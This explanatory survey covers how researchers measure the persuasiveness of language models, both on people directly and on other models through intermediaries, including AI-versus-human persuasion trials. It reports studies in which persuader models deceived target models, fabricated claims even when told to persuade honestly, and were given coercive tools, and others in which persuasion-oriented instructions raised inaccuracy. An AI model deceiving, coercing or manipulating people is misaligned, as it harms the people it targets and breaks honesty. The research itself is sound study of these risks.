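# Measuring how persuasive language models are, directly and through intermediaries

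## What persuasion is, and how direct and indirect influence differ

Persuasion is a change in belief, attitude or choice caused by communication. Researchers have long studied how people persuade each other. Since large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) began to write fluent arguments, researchers have also measured how well these models persuade people and other models.

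Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre, and one resident opposes the plan. In one case, a language model writes an argument for the charge and the resident reads it. In another, the model sends the same argument to a second language model that is summarising the plan for the resident, who reads only the summary.

Measuring direct influence requires the resident's position before and after reading, and an estimate of what it would have been without reading. When the influence is indirect, the second model may have left the argument out, toned it down, or added a better one. It may have come to support the charge, or it may have copied a paragraph without changing the position it gives when asked. The resident may have come to favor the charge because of plain facts that any summary would contain. An experimenter therefore also needs to know what the second model read,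 what it wrote, what position it gave, and what it would have written without the argument.

The persuader is the model or person trying to move someone toward a stated position. The target is the person or model whose position the experimenter measures. An intermediary is a person or model that receives the persuader's message and then speaks to the target. Direct influence is the shift in the target's position when the target reads the persuader's own words. Indirect influence is the shift when the persuader reaches the target only through an intermediary.

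### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Argument is only one way to change what someone does. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which one model tries to get another to approve a flawed proposal, and it defines persuasion, deception and coercion in terms that can be applied to transcripts. In persuasion, the target takes the persuader's information, arguments or framings into its own reasoning and comes to prefer the requested action. In deception, the target is given false premises. In coercion, the target gives in to avoid penalties that the other party threatens and imposes.

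Honest persuasion, deception and coercion are easier to tell apart in theory than in logs of actual runs. Smith and colleagues counted a statement as a false claim if it contradicted the documents in the scenario, whether it was about the world or the persuader's own powers. They also asked the persuader after each run whether it had said anything it believed to be false. To test coercion, they gave the persuader tools that could really disrupt the target's work or put a named human at risk of harm. Models told to persuade honestly still sometimes made things up. Deception moved the targets much further than honest persuasion did, so a few undetected lies would make a model look better at honest persuasion than it is.

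Their definition covers only deliberate influence, so it fits a persuader but not always an intermediary. The second model in the example is asked only to summarise, not to argue for or against the road charge, yet its summary may be what changes the resident's mind. An account of indirect influence has to include participants that pass on a message without any aim of their own.

### Networks, links and hops

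A communication network is a set of nodes, each a person or a model, joined by directed links that show who can read whom. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a study of persuasion in simulated social networks, follows the usual convention that a link from A to B means information flows from A to B, so B reads A. On a social media platform, B would be following A, so the link points from the followed account to the follower. A hop is one crossing of a link.

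The smallest useful network is a pair, with one arrow from the persuader to the target. If the target can reply, a second arrow runs the other way.

In a chain of three, the persuader influences the intermediary, and the intermediary influences the target. The persuader's message must not reach the target directly. If the resident in the example sees both the summary and the original argument, their final position alone will not show how much each influenced them.

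A larger graph usually has several routes between any two nodes. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* used graphs of 18 to 42 nodes, with links copied from real Twitter networks. A target in these graphs may see the persuader's post directly (one hop) and then see a neighbour's rewording of it (two hops). Graphs can also contain loops, so a message can return to its author in someone else's words.

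An exposure is one occasion on which a target sees a message. A record of a link between A and B shows only that B could read A's messages. It doesn't show whether B was exposed to a given message or whether the exposure changed anything.

### Two-step flow

Communication researchers were studying how influence passes from a source through an intermediary to an audience decades before anyone could build such a chain out of language models. During the American presidential campaign of 1940, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed the same voters in an Ohio town, hoping to observe people changing their minds. Few did. Elihu Katz, Lazarsfeld's student and later his co-author, recalls in *His Master's Voice* (2022) that those who did credited other people as often as they credited radio or newspapers.

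According to the two-step flow hypothesis, ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to "the less active sections of the population", as Katz put it in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957). Opinion leaders came from every social class, but they followed the media more closely than the people they talked to.

The hypothesis was very hard to test. The first evidence came from people who described themselves as givers or takers of advice, and some later surveys found more self-declared leaders than followers. Katz (2015), in *Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?*, reads this as a sign that leaders may be influencing one another, though people might also call themselves leaders out of vanity. Researchers then tried to interview both people in a conversation by asking respondents for the names and addresses of those they had talked to. These interviews could still miss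 influence that people were unaware of, since someone may not know that others imitate them or that they have been manipulated. Researchers could also mistake agreement for influence. Two friends may agree because one of them dropped the friends who disagreed. Katz calls this selection, and researchers cannot distinguish it from persuasion by surveying only who agrees with whom.

Sampling was another obstacle. Mapping influence requires data on everybody in a group, but a representative survey picks scattered people who are mostly strangers to each other. Katz and two colleagues avoided this problem in a study of how doctors took up a new antibiotic. They approached all the relevant doctors in four Midwestern towns, asked each to name his or her closest colleagues, and searched pharmacy records for the date of each doctor's first prescription, so the outcome no longer depended on anyone's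 memory. Uptake followed the classic curve, which climbs steeply once enough people have joined, only among doctors whom at least one colleague had named as a friend.

Reviewing this work, Katz concluded that two steps "are probably too few" and that leader and follower are mostly interchangeable roles. In the revised model, a multi-step flow, a message may pass through any number of people who also listen to each other. These intermediaries can weaken or block a message as well as spread it. Some later theorists describe the opinion leader as a critic who may protect a group from what the media tell it, although Katz notes that these accounts remain mostly untested.

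Experiments on language models avoid several of the difficulties of studying people. The experimenter decides who is connected to whom, so participants can't choose like-minded contacts unless the design allows it, and can log every message. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, add that an experimenter can put the same situation to a model as many times as needed to estimate how it responds, which is impossible with a person. Some influence still goes unnoticed, however. The models in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* seldom wrote that their view had changed, even when their answers to a fixed question after each round showed that it had.

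### Baselines and randomised comparisons

Some people change their answer to a question even when nobody has tried to persuade them, because they reconsidered, saw the news, or misread the question the first time. The baseline is the share of people who do this, or how far their answers move. A persuader's effect is only the change beyond that baseline.

The standard way to measure an argument's persuasive effect is a randomised comparison. Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 residents who oppose a road charge to two groups of 100, called arms. One arm reads the model's argument, and the other reads a text of the same length about library opening hours. Afterwards, 30 people in the first arm and 12 in the second favour the charge. The argument's estimated effect is 18 percentage points, the difference between 30% and 12%. Reporting 30 would overstate the effect, because about 12 people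 in the first arm would probably have come to favour the charge without reading the argument. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, including things nobody thought to record, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from what they read.

The meaning of a measured persuasive effect depends on what the comparison group reads. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1978 field experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues in which people were asked to let someone use a photocopier. A bare request got 60% compliance, and adding "because I am in a rush" raised that to 94%. But "because I need to make copies", which tells the listener nothing new, got 93%. The 34-point difference between the rush request and the bare request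 measures the effect of giving a reason at all, while the one-point difference between the two reasons measures the effect of giving a better one.

An indirect test, in which a resident reads a second model's summary, also needs a control arm where that model writes its summary without having seen the persuader's argument. Otherwise, any effect the summary has on its own would be attributed to the persuader.

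Singh and colleagues describe the ideal comparison as two identical situations that differ only in the message. Since that is impractical on a large scale, they approximate it with about 1.57 million pairs of tweets that have similar content but different numbers of likes. Most pairs come from the same company account and were posted within 45 days of each other. The data is plentiful, but the design is weaker than the ideal because nobody randomly assigned which wording went out on which day. Pairs were also selected because one tweet had done better, so some of the difference in likes is bound to be luck.

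A baseline can also mislead by being too short. Smith and colleagues ended their baseline runs at the target's first decision, while a persuader instructed to exert influence could continue after a rejection, for up to four messages from each side. They note that their estimates therefore include the effect of giving the target more chances to approve. If a hypothetical target approves a bad proposal 10% of the time regardless of what anyone writes, and decides four times independently, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Compared with a single decision, that is an apparent effect of 24 points from a persuader with no influence. The real inflation is probably smaller, because a model that has just refused and given its reasons is likely to refuse again. Giving the baseline the same number of turns would remove the problem.

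### Why a test of pairs may mislead

A pair is the easiest network to test, but the result may not be a property of the persuader that holds wherever that persuader is used. There are several reasons to doubt that the result would hold in systems of agents (models that act with some independence and read one another's output).

When influence is indirect, the target may never see the words the experimenter tested. Models that retell a message change it, and how much depends on their instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports a rerun of a telephone-game study in which meaning decayed faster once the models were no longer told to be accurate. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) lists earlier work that found similar distortion in chains of translation. Searching the intermediary's text for the persuader's arguments can also miss influence that gets through. In the chains of three models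 in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), planted comments shifted the judgement of a model that saw them, and part of the shift reached later models, though hardly any of the planted claims appeared in what the models passed on.

A target in a pair hears from only one source, while a target in a network also sees how many of its contacts have already taken a side. Baumann and Starnini found that a small open model almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but did so far more often when 20 of 100 had, although the fraction is the same. Repetition adds to this effect because several weak exposures give a target several chances to agree. The same arithmetic inflated the baseline above.

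Influence can also run in loops. *Contagion Networks* (2026) examines systems in which agents judge one another's work and those judgements shape what the agents write next. The group can drift toward a single way of reasoning even when each agent behaves as its designers expect, and tests of individual agents would not show this drift.

Small tests can still be useful. Baumann and Starnini could predict quite closely how posts would spread through simulated networks of 1,000 agents from the responses of single agents, provided they had measured those responses at the right number of contacts. Their agents had no memory and could only share a post or decline to, so there was a manageable number of situations to test in advance, each defined by the post, the number of contacts and how many of them shared it. When agents rewrite what they read, the number of possible situations is unlimited,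 and the message that will reach the last agent can't be tested in advance because the other agents haven't written it yet.

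## Deciding what counts as having been persuaded

Suppose a resident who opposes a road charge reads the model's argument and moves from 20 to 35 on a 100-point scale of support. She still says "oppose" when asked to choose between "support" and "oppose", and she refuses to sign a petition for the charge, but she tells the researcher that the argument was excellent. Whether she counts as persuaded depends on which of these outcomes the experimenter measures. An experimenter who chooses after seeing the results can often find one that shows persuasion, so experimenters should choose before the first run.

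### Attitude scales

On a self-reported attitude scale, people place themselves somewhere between full opposition and full support. In the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants read a policy, rated it on three sliders from 0 to 100, had a conversation about it, and rated it again on the same sliders. Their average rating rose from 50.06 to 60.73. Using three sliders reduces the effect of misreading one of them. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people's answers to related questions rise and fall together, was 0.90 before the conversation and 0.92 after it. The sliders therefore measured much the same thing, though that could include a wish to please the researcher.

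If some texts argue for a policy and others against it, shifts in readers' opinions in opposite directions cancel out in a plain average. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study of 7,996 readers that avoids this by counting shifts towards a paragraph's position as positive and shifts away from it as negative. Other people had rated each paragraph beforehand to establish which side it took.

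A scale detects small shifts, including shifts away from the persuader's position. But it treats a move from 20 to 35 the same as a move from 45 to 60, even though only the second crosses from opposition to support. Moving a slider also has no consequences for the participant.

### Switching from one answer to another

The alternative is to give the target a few fixed answers and count switches. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, define three rates for experiments in which one model tries to persuade another. Call the target's original answer y_B, the answer the persuader argues for y_A, and the target's final answer ŷ. Over N attempts:

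- persuasion rate = (number of attempts where ŷ = y_A) / N
- remain rate = (number of attempts where ŷ = y_B) / N
- other rate = 1 − (persuasion rate + remain rate)

The other rate covers targets that move to a third answer, refuse, or reply with something unusable. If 100 targets oppose the road charge at first, and afterwards 30 support it, 55 still oppose it, 10 are neutral and 5 refuse to answer, the rates are 30%, 55% and 15%. It would be true to report that 45% gave up their original answer, but a third of those targets never adopted the persuader's position.

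A persuasion rate also depends on how far the target model has to move. For opinion questions, Zhao and colleagues used the answers support, neutral and oppose, and set the goal one step from the target's starting answer. Models that started at support or oppose had to move to neutral, and neutral models had to move to a randomly chosen side. The researchers deliberately excluded full reversals. A high rate on these questions can therefore mean that many models softened their position, which is easier than changing sides.

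Categories miss any movement that stops short of the next category. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues also had targets give a score from 1 to 5 and calculated a normalised change. They divided movement towards the persuader's end of the scale by the distance the target had left to go, and movement away by the distance to the other end. If the persuader argues for 5, a target that goes from 2 to 4 moves two of the three available points and scores 0.67, while one that goes from 4 to 2 scores −0.67. A step from 4 to 5 scores 1, the same as a move from 1 to 5, so the raw change is worth reporting too.

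### Targets that already agree

The definition of the persuasion rate requires y_A and y_B to differ. Otherwise, a target that agreed from the start and didn't change its position would count as persuaded.

Suppose 40 of a town's 100 residents support the charge before reading an argument for it. After everyone reads the argument, those 40 still support the charge and so do 12 of the other 60. The argument's persuasion rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%, although 52% of residents now support the charge. In a second town of 100, where 70 residents start out in favour and 6 of the other 30 switch, the rate is again 20%, but final support is 76%. Comparing final support would make the same argument look much stronger in the second town.

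If a study measures persuasion only among people who opposed the position at the start, the experimenter has to select the control arm the same way, using answers given before anyone read anything. Some people who answered "oppose" did so by mistake or were close to undecided, and selecting only opponents raises their share of the sample. The control arm shows how many of them switch unprompted.

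Targets that already agree are still worth analysing separately, because a bad argument may drive them away.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* scores targets on a scale from 0 to 1. It calls targets that end on one side "pre-aligned" if their score changed by less than 0.10, and "converted" if they moved at least that far towards that side. The supporting side begins at 0.60, so a target that goes from 0.65 to 0.80 counts as converted even though it agreed all along. In runs with one persuader and targets built on GPT-4o, 53.4% of targets converted to the persuader's side by this definition. The share that changed sides may be much smaller, because the prompts in those runs gave every target a starting stance between neutral and strong agreement.

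### The probability-weighted stance probe

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An experimenter with access to these probabilities can see how likely the model is to give each answer, as well as which answer it gives.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* uses them in its stance probe, the fixed question that targets answer before the first round and after every round. The target sees a statement and seven options, from A (strongly disagree) through D (neutral) to G (strongly agree). The researchers take the probability of each letter, rescale the seven so that they add up to 1, and calculate a weighted average:

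b = Σ pₖ(k − 1)/6, for k = 1 to 7

Here pₖ is the probability of the k-th option. Certainty in "strongly disagree" gives 0, certainty in "neutral" gives 0.5, and certainty in "strongly agree" gives 1.

Suppose the seven probabilities before the attempt are (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0). Then

b = (0.1×1 + 0.2×2 + 0.2×3 + 0.4×4 + 0.1×5)/6 = 3.2/6 ≈ 0.533

After the attempt they are (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), and

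b = (0.1×2 + 0.2×3 + 0.4×4 + 0.2×5 + 0.1×6)/6 = 4.0/6 ≈ 0.667

The stance has moved by 0.133. The most likely option is "lean to agree" both times, so an experimenter who recorded only that option would report no change. But under the study's thresholds, this target has gone from neutral to supportive and counts as converted.

Very different answers can also have the same average. A model that splits its probability evenly between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" scores 0.5, the same as one that puts it all on "neutral", so it is worth keeping the seven probabilities alongside b. The formula also assumes that the options are evenly spaced. Rescaling can hide refusals, because if a model gives a 90% probability to declining the question, b describes only the remaining 10%. The researchers stored the original probabilities, so such cases can be found.

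The probe can't be used on people, or on models whose providers don't reveal token probabilities. For those models, an experimenter can ask the question many times and use how often each answer comes up instead.

### Real choices

A choice with consequences, such as donating money or signing a petition, is harder to dismiss as politeness. For a model acting as an agent, the equivalent is a decision such as approving the flawed proposals in Smith and colleagues' experiments.

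*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. In one of its studies, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. How much participants said they had learned predicted attitude change (a correlation of 0.85) but not behaviour (−0.16). The p-value reported for the second correlation, 0.70, implies only about eight data points, which are probably averages for different strategies. A moderate relationship could easily go undetected with so few. The correlations also can't show whether an individual who changes their mind becomes more likely to sign.

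People's choices depend on more than whether they were persuaded. Someone may be convinced but have no money to donate, or may sign a petition just to end the conversation. A yes-or-no choice also misses changes in attitude that don't lead to action, so detecting an effect may take many more participants than it would with a rating scale. But if the concern is that models will talk people into doing things, measuring attitudes is not an adequate substitute for measuring actions.

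### Why a rating of persuasiveness is not a shift

It is much easier to ask people how persuasive a text is than to measure whether it changed their minds. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), participants rated replies to vaccine-sceptical posts on eight seven-point items, including how convincing and how logical they were. None of the items measured the rater's own view of vaccines, so someone who already supported vaccination could give a reply full marks without changing their mind.

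People's existing opinions also affect their ratings. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) compared an affirmative chatbot with a critical one. Participants rated the chatbot that shared their existing opinion as more persuasive, but these ratings differed substantially from the change in their opinions. A high rating may therefore show that the reader agrees with the text.

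Raters also disagree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and any two raters agreed only 56% of the time. A language model acting as a judge matched the majority choice 72% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority vote averages out individual quirks and is easier to match than one person's choice. A fairer test left out one rater at a time and compared how often that person and the judge each agreed with the remaining raters. The judge agreed at least as often in 84% of comparisons. It can therefore stand in for a typical rater, though it is still predicting how people would rate an argument.

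Predicting whether a text changed someone's mind is harder. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite challenges, and award a symbol to any reply that changes their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view. The models were wrong between 41% and 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178.

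Most of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's errors were accepting replies that had failed to persuade the poster, while most of GLM-4.7's were rejecting replies that had worked. Yet the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the human posters, so a panel of judge models may repeat a shared mistake. Some of the disagreement with posters may come from the human data, since a poster who gives no award may still have changed their mind a little, or may never have read the reply.

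Human experts may not do much better at predicting what will persuade others. Singh and colleagues compared how much a company's marketers spent on each of more than 1,000 advertisements with how well the advertisements performed, and found correlations from 0.04 to 0.21. They call these correlations not significant, but the p-values in their table are tiny, which suggests that the relationships are weak rather than absent.

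### PersuasionBench: likes in place of new trials

Asking people for their opinions before and after every message is expensive, and the results may not hold for another audience or at another time. Singh and colleagues built PersuasionBench, a set of automated tests, to avoid running a new human trial for every model. Its main data are the tweet pairs described in the previous section, in which two similar tweets received different numbers of likes.

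In one test, a model is given both tweets in a pair and picks the one that got more likes. Each pair appears in both orders, so always picking the first tweet doesn't improve a model's score. GPT-4o, given ten worked examples, was right about 60% to 62% of the time. A much smaller model that Singh and colleagues trained on this kind of data reached 77% to 81%.

Another test measures writing. The model receives the less popular tweet and writes an improved version. Nobody has posted the new version, so it has no likes, and Singh and colleagues trained a judge model, the Oracle, to predict likes and compare the new versions. They convert its judgments into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. They rate the original tweets in the same way. Overall, the less popular originals scored 979 and the more popular ones 1357.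 GPT-4o scored 1251, and the best version of the researchers' own model scored 1304.

These ratings depend on how accurate the Oracle is. It picked the more popular tweet 81% to 82% of the time, but Singh and colleagues had trained it on the whole dataset, including the test pairs, so that accuracy is weak evidence of how well it judges tweets it has never seen. They also trained their own model on much of the same data by the same method, so the Oracle may favour that model's tweets because the two make the same mistakes.

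Likes are an uncertain proxy for persuasion, because a follower who already agrees with a tweet can like it, and someone whose mind it changes can scroll past without liking it. Likes also depend on how many people saw the tweet.

Singh and colleagues compared their results with human data and describe the two as fairly consistent. One comparison used votes on AI-written social media captions, though these votes are also ratings. Given five examples to learn from, their two main models were right 59% and 63% of the time about whether users would vote a caption up or down, compared with 50% for guessing.

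The other comparison is more relevant because it used data from an earlier Anthropic study that recorded people's opinions before and after they read an AI-written argument. Each model predicted a person's final opinion from their first opinion and the argument. The rank correlation between predicted and actual opinions was 0.51 for GPT-4o, 0.47 for the researchers' model and 0.23 for GPT-4. The results don't include a score for repeating the person's first opinion, which may be a good guess when few people change their minds. The comparison also tests whether a model can predict persuasion, not whether tweets that the Oracle prefers would persuade anyone.

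PersuasionBench is best suited to comparing how well models predict and imitate popular company tweets. Researchers can use its scores to help choose which models to test on people, but not to estimate how many minds a model would change.

### Do models have beliefs to change?

When the target is a model, there may be no belief to change. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* cites earlier work finding that models' apparent attitudes can be unstable and depend on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues accept that models lack mental states in the human sense. On this view, a probe records only how a model responds to a particular text. Adding an argument changes the text, so the answer changes, as it might if someone rephrased the question.

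Several findings fit this view. All eight models that Chen and colleagues tested were more resistant when asked whether a reply would change the poster's view than when playing the poster. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, each target's prompt describes its stance and the probe includes recent posts, so the answer may partly repeat that text. An experimenter can also delete the argument and ask again, which is impossible with a person. A model with no memory of the conversation then returns to its original answers, apart from random variation.

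Studies can answer this objection by claiming only a measured change. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* treats belief as movement on the probe, and Zhao and colleagues define persuasion as a change in the target's label after a message. In a randomised comparison where the prompts differ only in the argument, a reliable difference between the arms is an effect of the argument, whether or not the model believes anything. That effect can also matter in practice, for example when a message leads an agent to approve a payment.

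This defence works only if evaluators keep to the narrower claim. A shift on one probe doesn't show that the model would give the same answer to a differently worded question, defend the position in another conversation, or act on it. Evaluators who want to claim any of these have to measure it.

### Room to move, wording, order and time

A bounded scale limits how much persuasion a study can measure. The average rating in the counterspeech study was 6 out of 7, so even a perfect message could have raised it by only one point. If a target starts at 95 out of 100, a study can't show much difference between a weak persuader and a strong one. Statements that divide opinion leave more room, which is partly why *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* uses 55 newly written ones. The paper also first probes each model with no other context to find its default stance. A check like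 this can reveal statements that leave no room for movement.

Some people and models tend to agree with whatever they read, so question wording can create apparent agreement. To check for this, an experimenter can ask half the targets whether the city should introduce the charge and the other half whether it should not, then reverse the second group's scores. Each target needs the same wording before and after the persuasion attempt.

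The order of the options also matters. In their factual questions, Zhao and colleagues always put the correct answer at A and the persuader's at D, and swapping the two changed the persuasion rates. Randomising the order across targets, while keeping it fixed for each target, prevents a preference for one position from being counted as persuasion.

An answer given straight after a message shows only an immediate effect, and Zhao and colleagues note that their measure doesn't capture durable change. To find out whether people stay persuaded, researchers have to question both arms again days or weeks later. The equivalent for a model is to give it unrelated tasks in the same conversation and then repeat the probe. If the model keeps notes between conversations, the experimenter can also start a new conversation with only those notes and ask again.

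## Testing direct influence on people

Trials on real participants use the same design as the randomised comparison in the road-charge example. In many of them, however, people talk with the model instead of reading a finished text, so the model can respond to each person's doubts.

### How a trial runs

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Its three experiments show the usual steps in this kind of test.

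1. The researchers recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and turned away anyone who failed a short writing test.
2. Each participant received a political statement, rated their agreement with it on three scales from 0 to 100, and explained their view in their own words.
3. Software randomly assigned participants either to a persuading model or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. It also chose the model and the persuasion strategy at random.
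4. Participants in the conversation arms exchanged messages with the model for two to ten turns. They could leave after the second.
5. Everyone rated the statement again on the same scales.
6. One month after the first experiment, the researchers contacted its participants and asked again.

Researchers compare the arms' average final ratings, in points on the 100-point scale, and usually adjust for each person's first rating. Someone who starts at 80 will probably end near 80 in any arm, so much of the variation in final ratings comes from people's starting views. Removing that variation makes the estimate of the persuader's effect more precise.

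Dropouts can undo the randomisation. If the model annoys some people so much that they leave before the second rating, those who stay will look more persuaded than the whole arm was. Between 2% and 4% of participants in the *Science* study dropped out after assignment. The researchers repeated their analysis using each dropout's first rating as their final one, as if their opinion hadn't changed, and the main results held.

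*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), a *Nature* study of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, found that talking with a model could shift which candidate people preferred.

### What each comparison group rules out

A control group that has no conversation provides a baseline, but it doesn't show how ten minutes of chatting, whatever the topic, affects someone's mood or patience. Giving the control group a neutral conversation accounts for that. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had control participants talk with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political, so the reported effects are shifts beyond those an ordinary chat produces.

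Researchers can measure what conversation adds by comparing it with a written message from the same model. In the *Science* study, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved participants by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved participants by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.6. Part of that gain may come from length, since several turns of conversation usually contain more than 200 words.

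Including a human persuader shows whether the model persuades better than a person would in its place, but it doesn't rule out any other explanation for the shift. The result depends on who the person is and how hard they try. An unpaid or bored volunteer is easy to outperform, so researchers in recent trials have paid human persuaders for success.

### Size, training and instructions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes a model more persuasive, starting with its size, which they measured by the amount of computation used to train it. They gave a set of openly available models identical conversational training to limit other differences between them. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3). Among models that had received different conversational training from their developers, the estimated increase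 was 0.3 points, but the interval (−1.2 to 1.9) was too wide to show whether persuasion rose or fell with computation.

Later training could matter more than a model's size. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably equally large, yet the later version was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is thought to be several times larger. The researchers project that a model trained with a hundred times the computation of the leading models of the time would gain only 3.2 points. That projection goes well beyond the data, and the sizes of the commercial models are estimates by outsiders.

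The researchers also tried to train models for persuasion. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no detectable difference. In a second method, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the participant's view, and the system sent the reply with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open models, but only 0.6 to the 9.8-point effect of commercial ones. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop persuaded about as well as the older GPT-4o. A developer's restrictions on its largest models would do little to stop someone who built such a system.

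The models' persuasiveness also depended on their instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive: deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which ties the position to that person's values. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average.

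The same changes often made the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and another, with web search, scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample, these scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the study's threshold for accuracy. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, its share of accurate claims was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

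The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also predicted which combination of model, training and instructions would persuade best. That combination moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

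### Paid volunteers and their attention

People who sign up for paid studies may be easier or harder to persuade than people who don't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that their participants weren't representative of the UK, but they say that weighting the results to match the population by age, sex and education made no substantive difference, and that earlier research found similar patterns of effects in online volunteers and representative samples. They expect comparisons, such as which instruction works better, to carry over more reliably than the exact number of points. But weighting can't correct for every difference between volunteers and other people. The sample includes 60-year-olds who enjoy arguing with strangers online but not those who would never start the conversation, and the two groups may respond differently.

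The other common complaint is that these trials pay for attention that a persuader would have to earn elsewhere. Participants in the *Science* study could leave after two turns and still receive their fixed payment, yet conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. This suggests that the conversations held people's interest once they had begun, but it is little evidence of how many people would start one without being paid. The researchers call this perhaps the most important limit on what AI persuasion could do in practice. The trials therefore estimate the effect of a conversation that takes place. Estimating the effect on a whole population would also require knowing how often such conversations happen.

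### Models against people paid to persuade

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Of 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with Claude and 354 chatted with a person. Persuaders argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Human persuaders could earn money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for, and quiz takers could earn money for correct answers.

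Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a human did. Both figures include agreement that the persuader didn't cause. Persuaders were equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer, so a quiz taker who ignored them would still have chosen the assigned answer on about half the questions.

People working alone got 70.2% of questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, accuracy was 78.0% and 62.4%, respectively.

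Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each question after that, while the humans stayed equally effective throughout. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers learned to distrust Claude, which fits their finding that people who had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude went along with it less afterwards. A trial with a single exchange would have missed this decline and overstated Claude's lead in a longer relationship.

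A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, is harder to interpret because it had no human persuaders. Liu and colleagues instead compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first study, on the question types both studies used, and found no clear difference overall. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so differences between the samples could have hidden a gap in persuasiveness or created one.

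The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online workers, who wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for stronger human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion, using models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, supported the work and employs several of the researchers.

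They found their best amateurs through a three-week tournament with 1,154 competitors. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and let them vote on which policies to argue about. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift beyond a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
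|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

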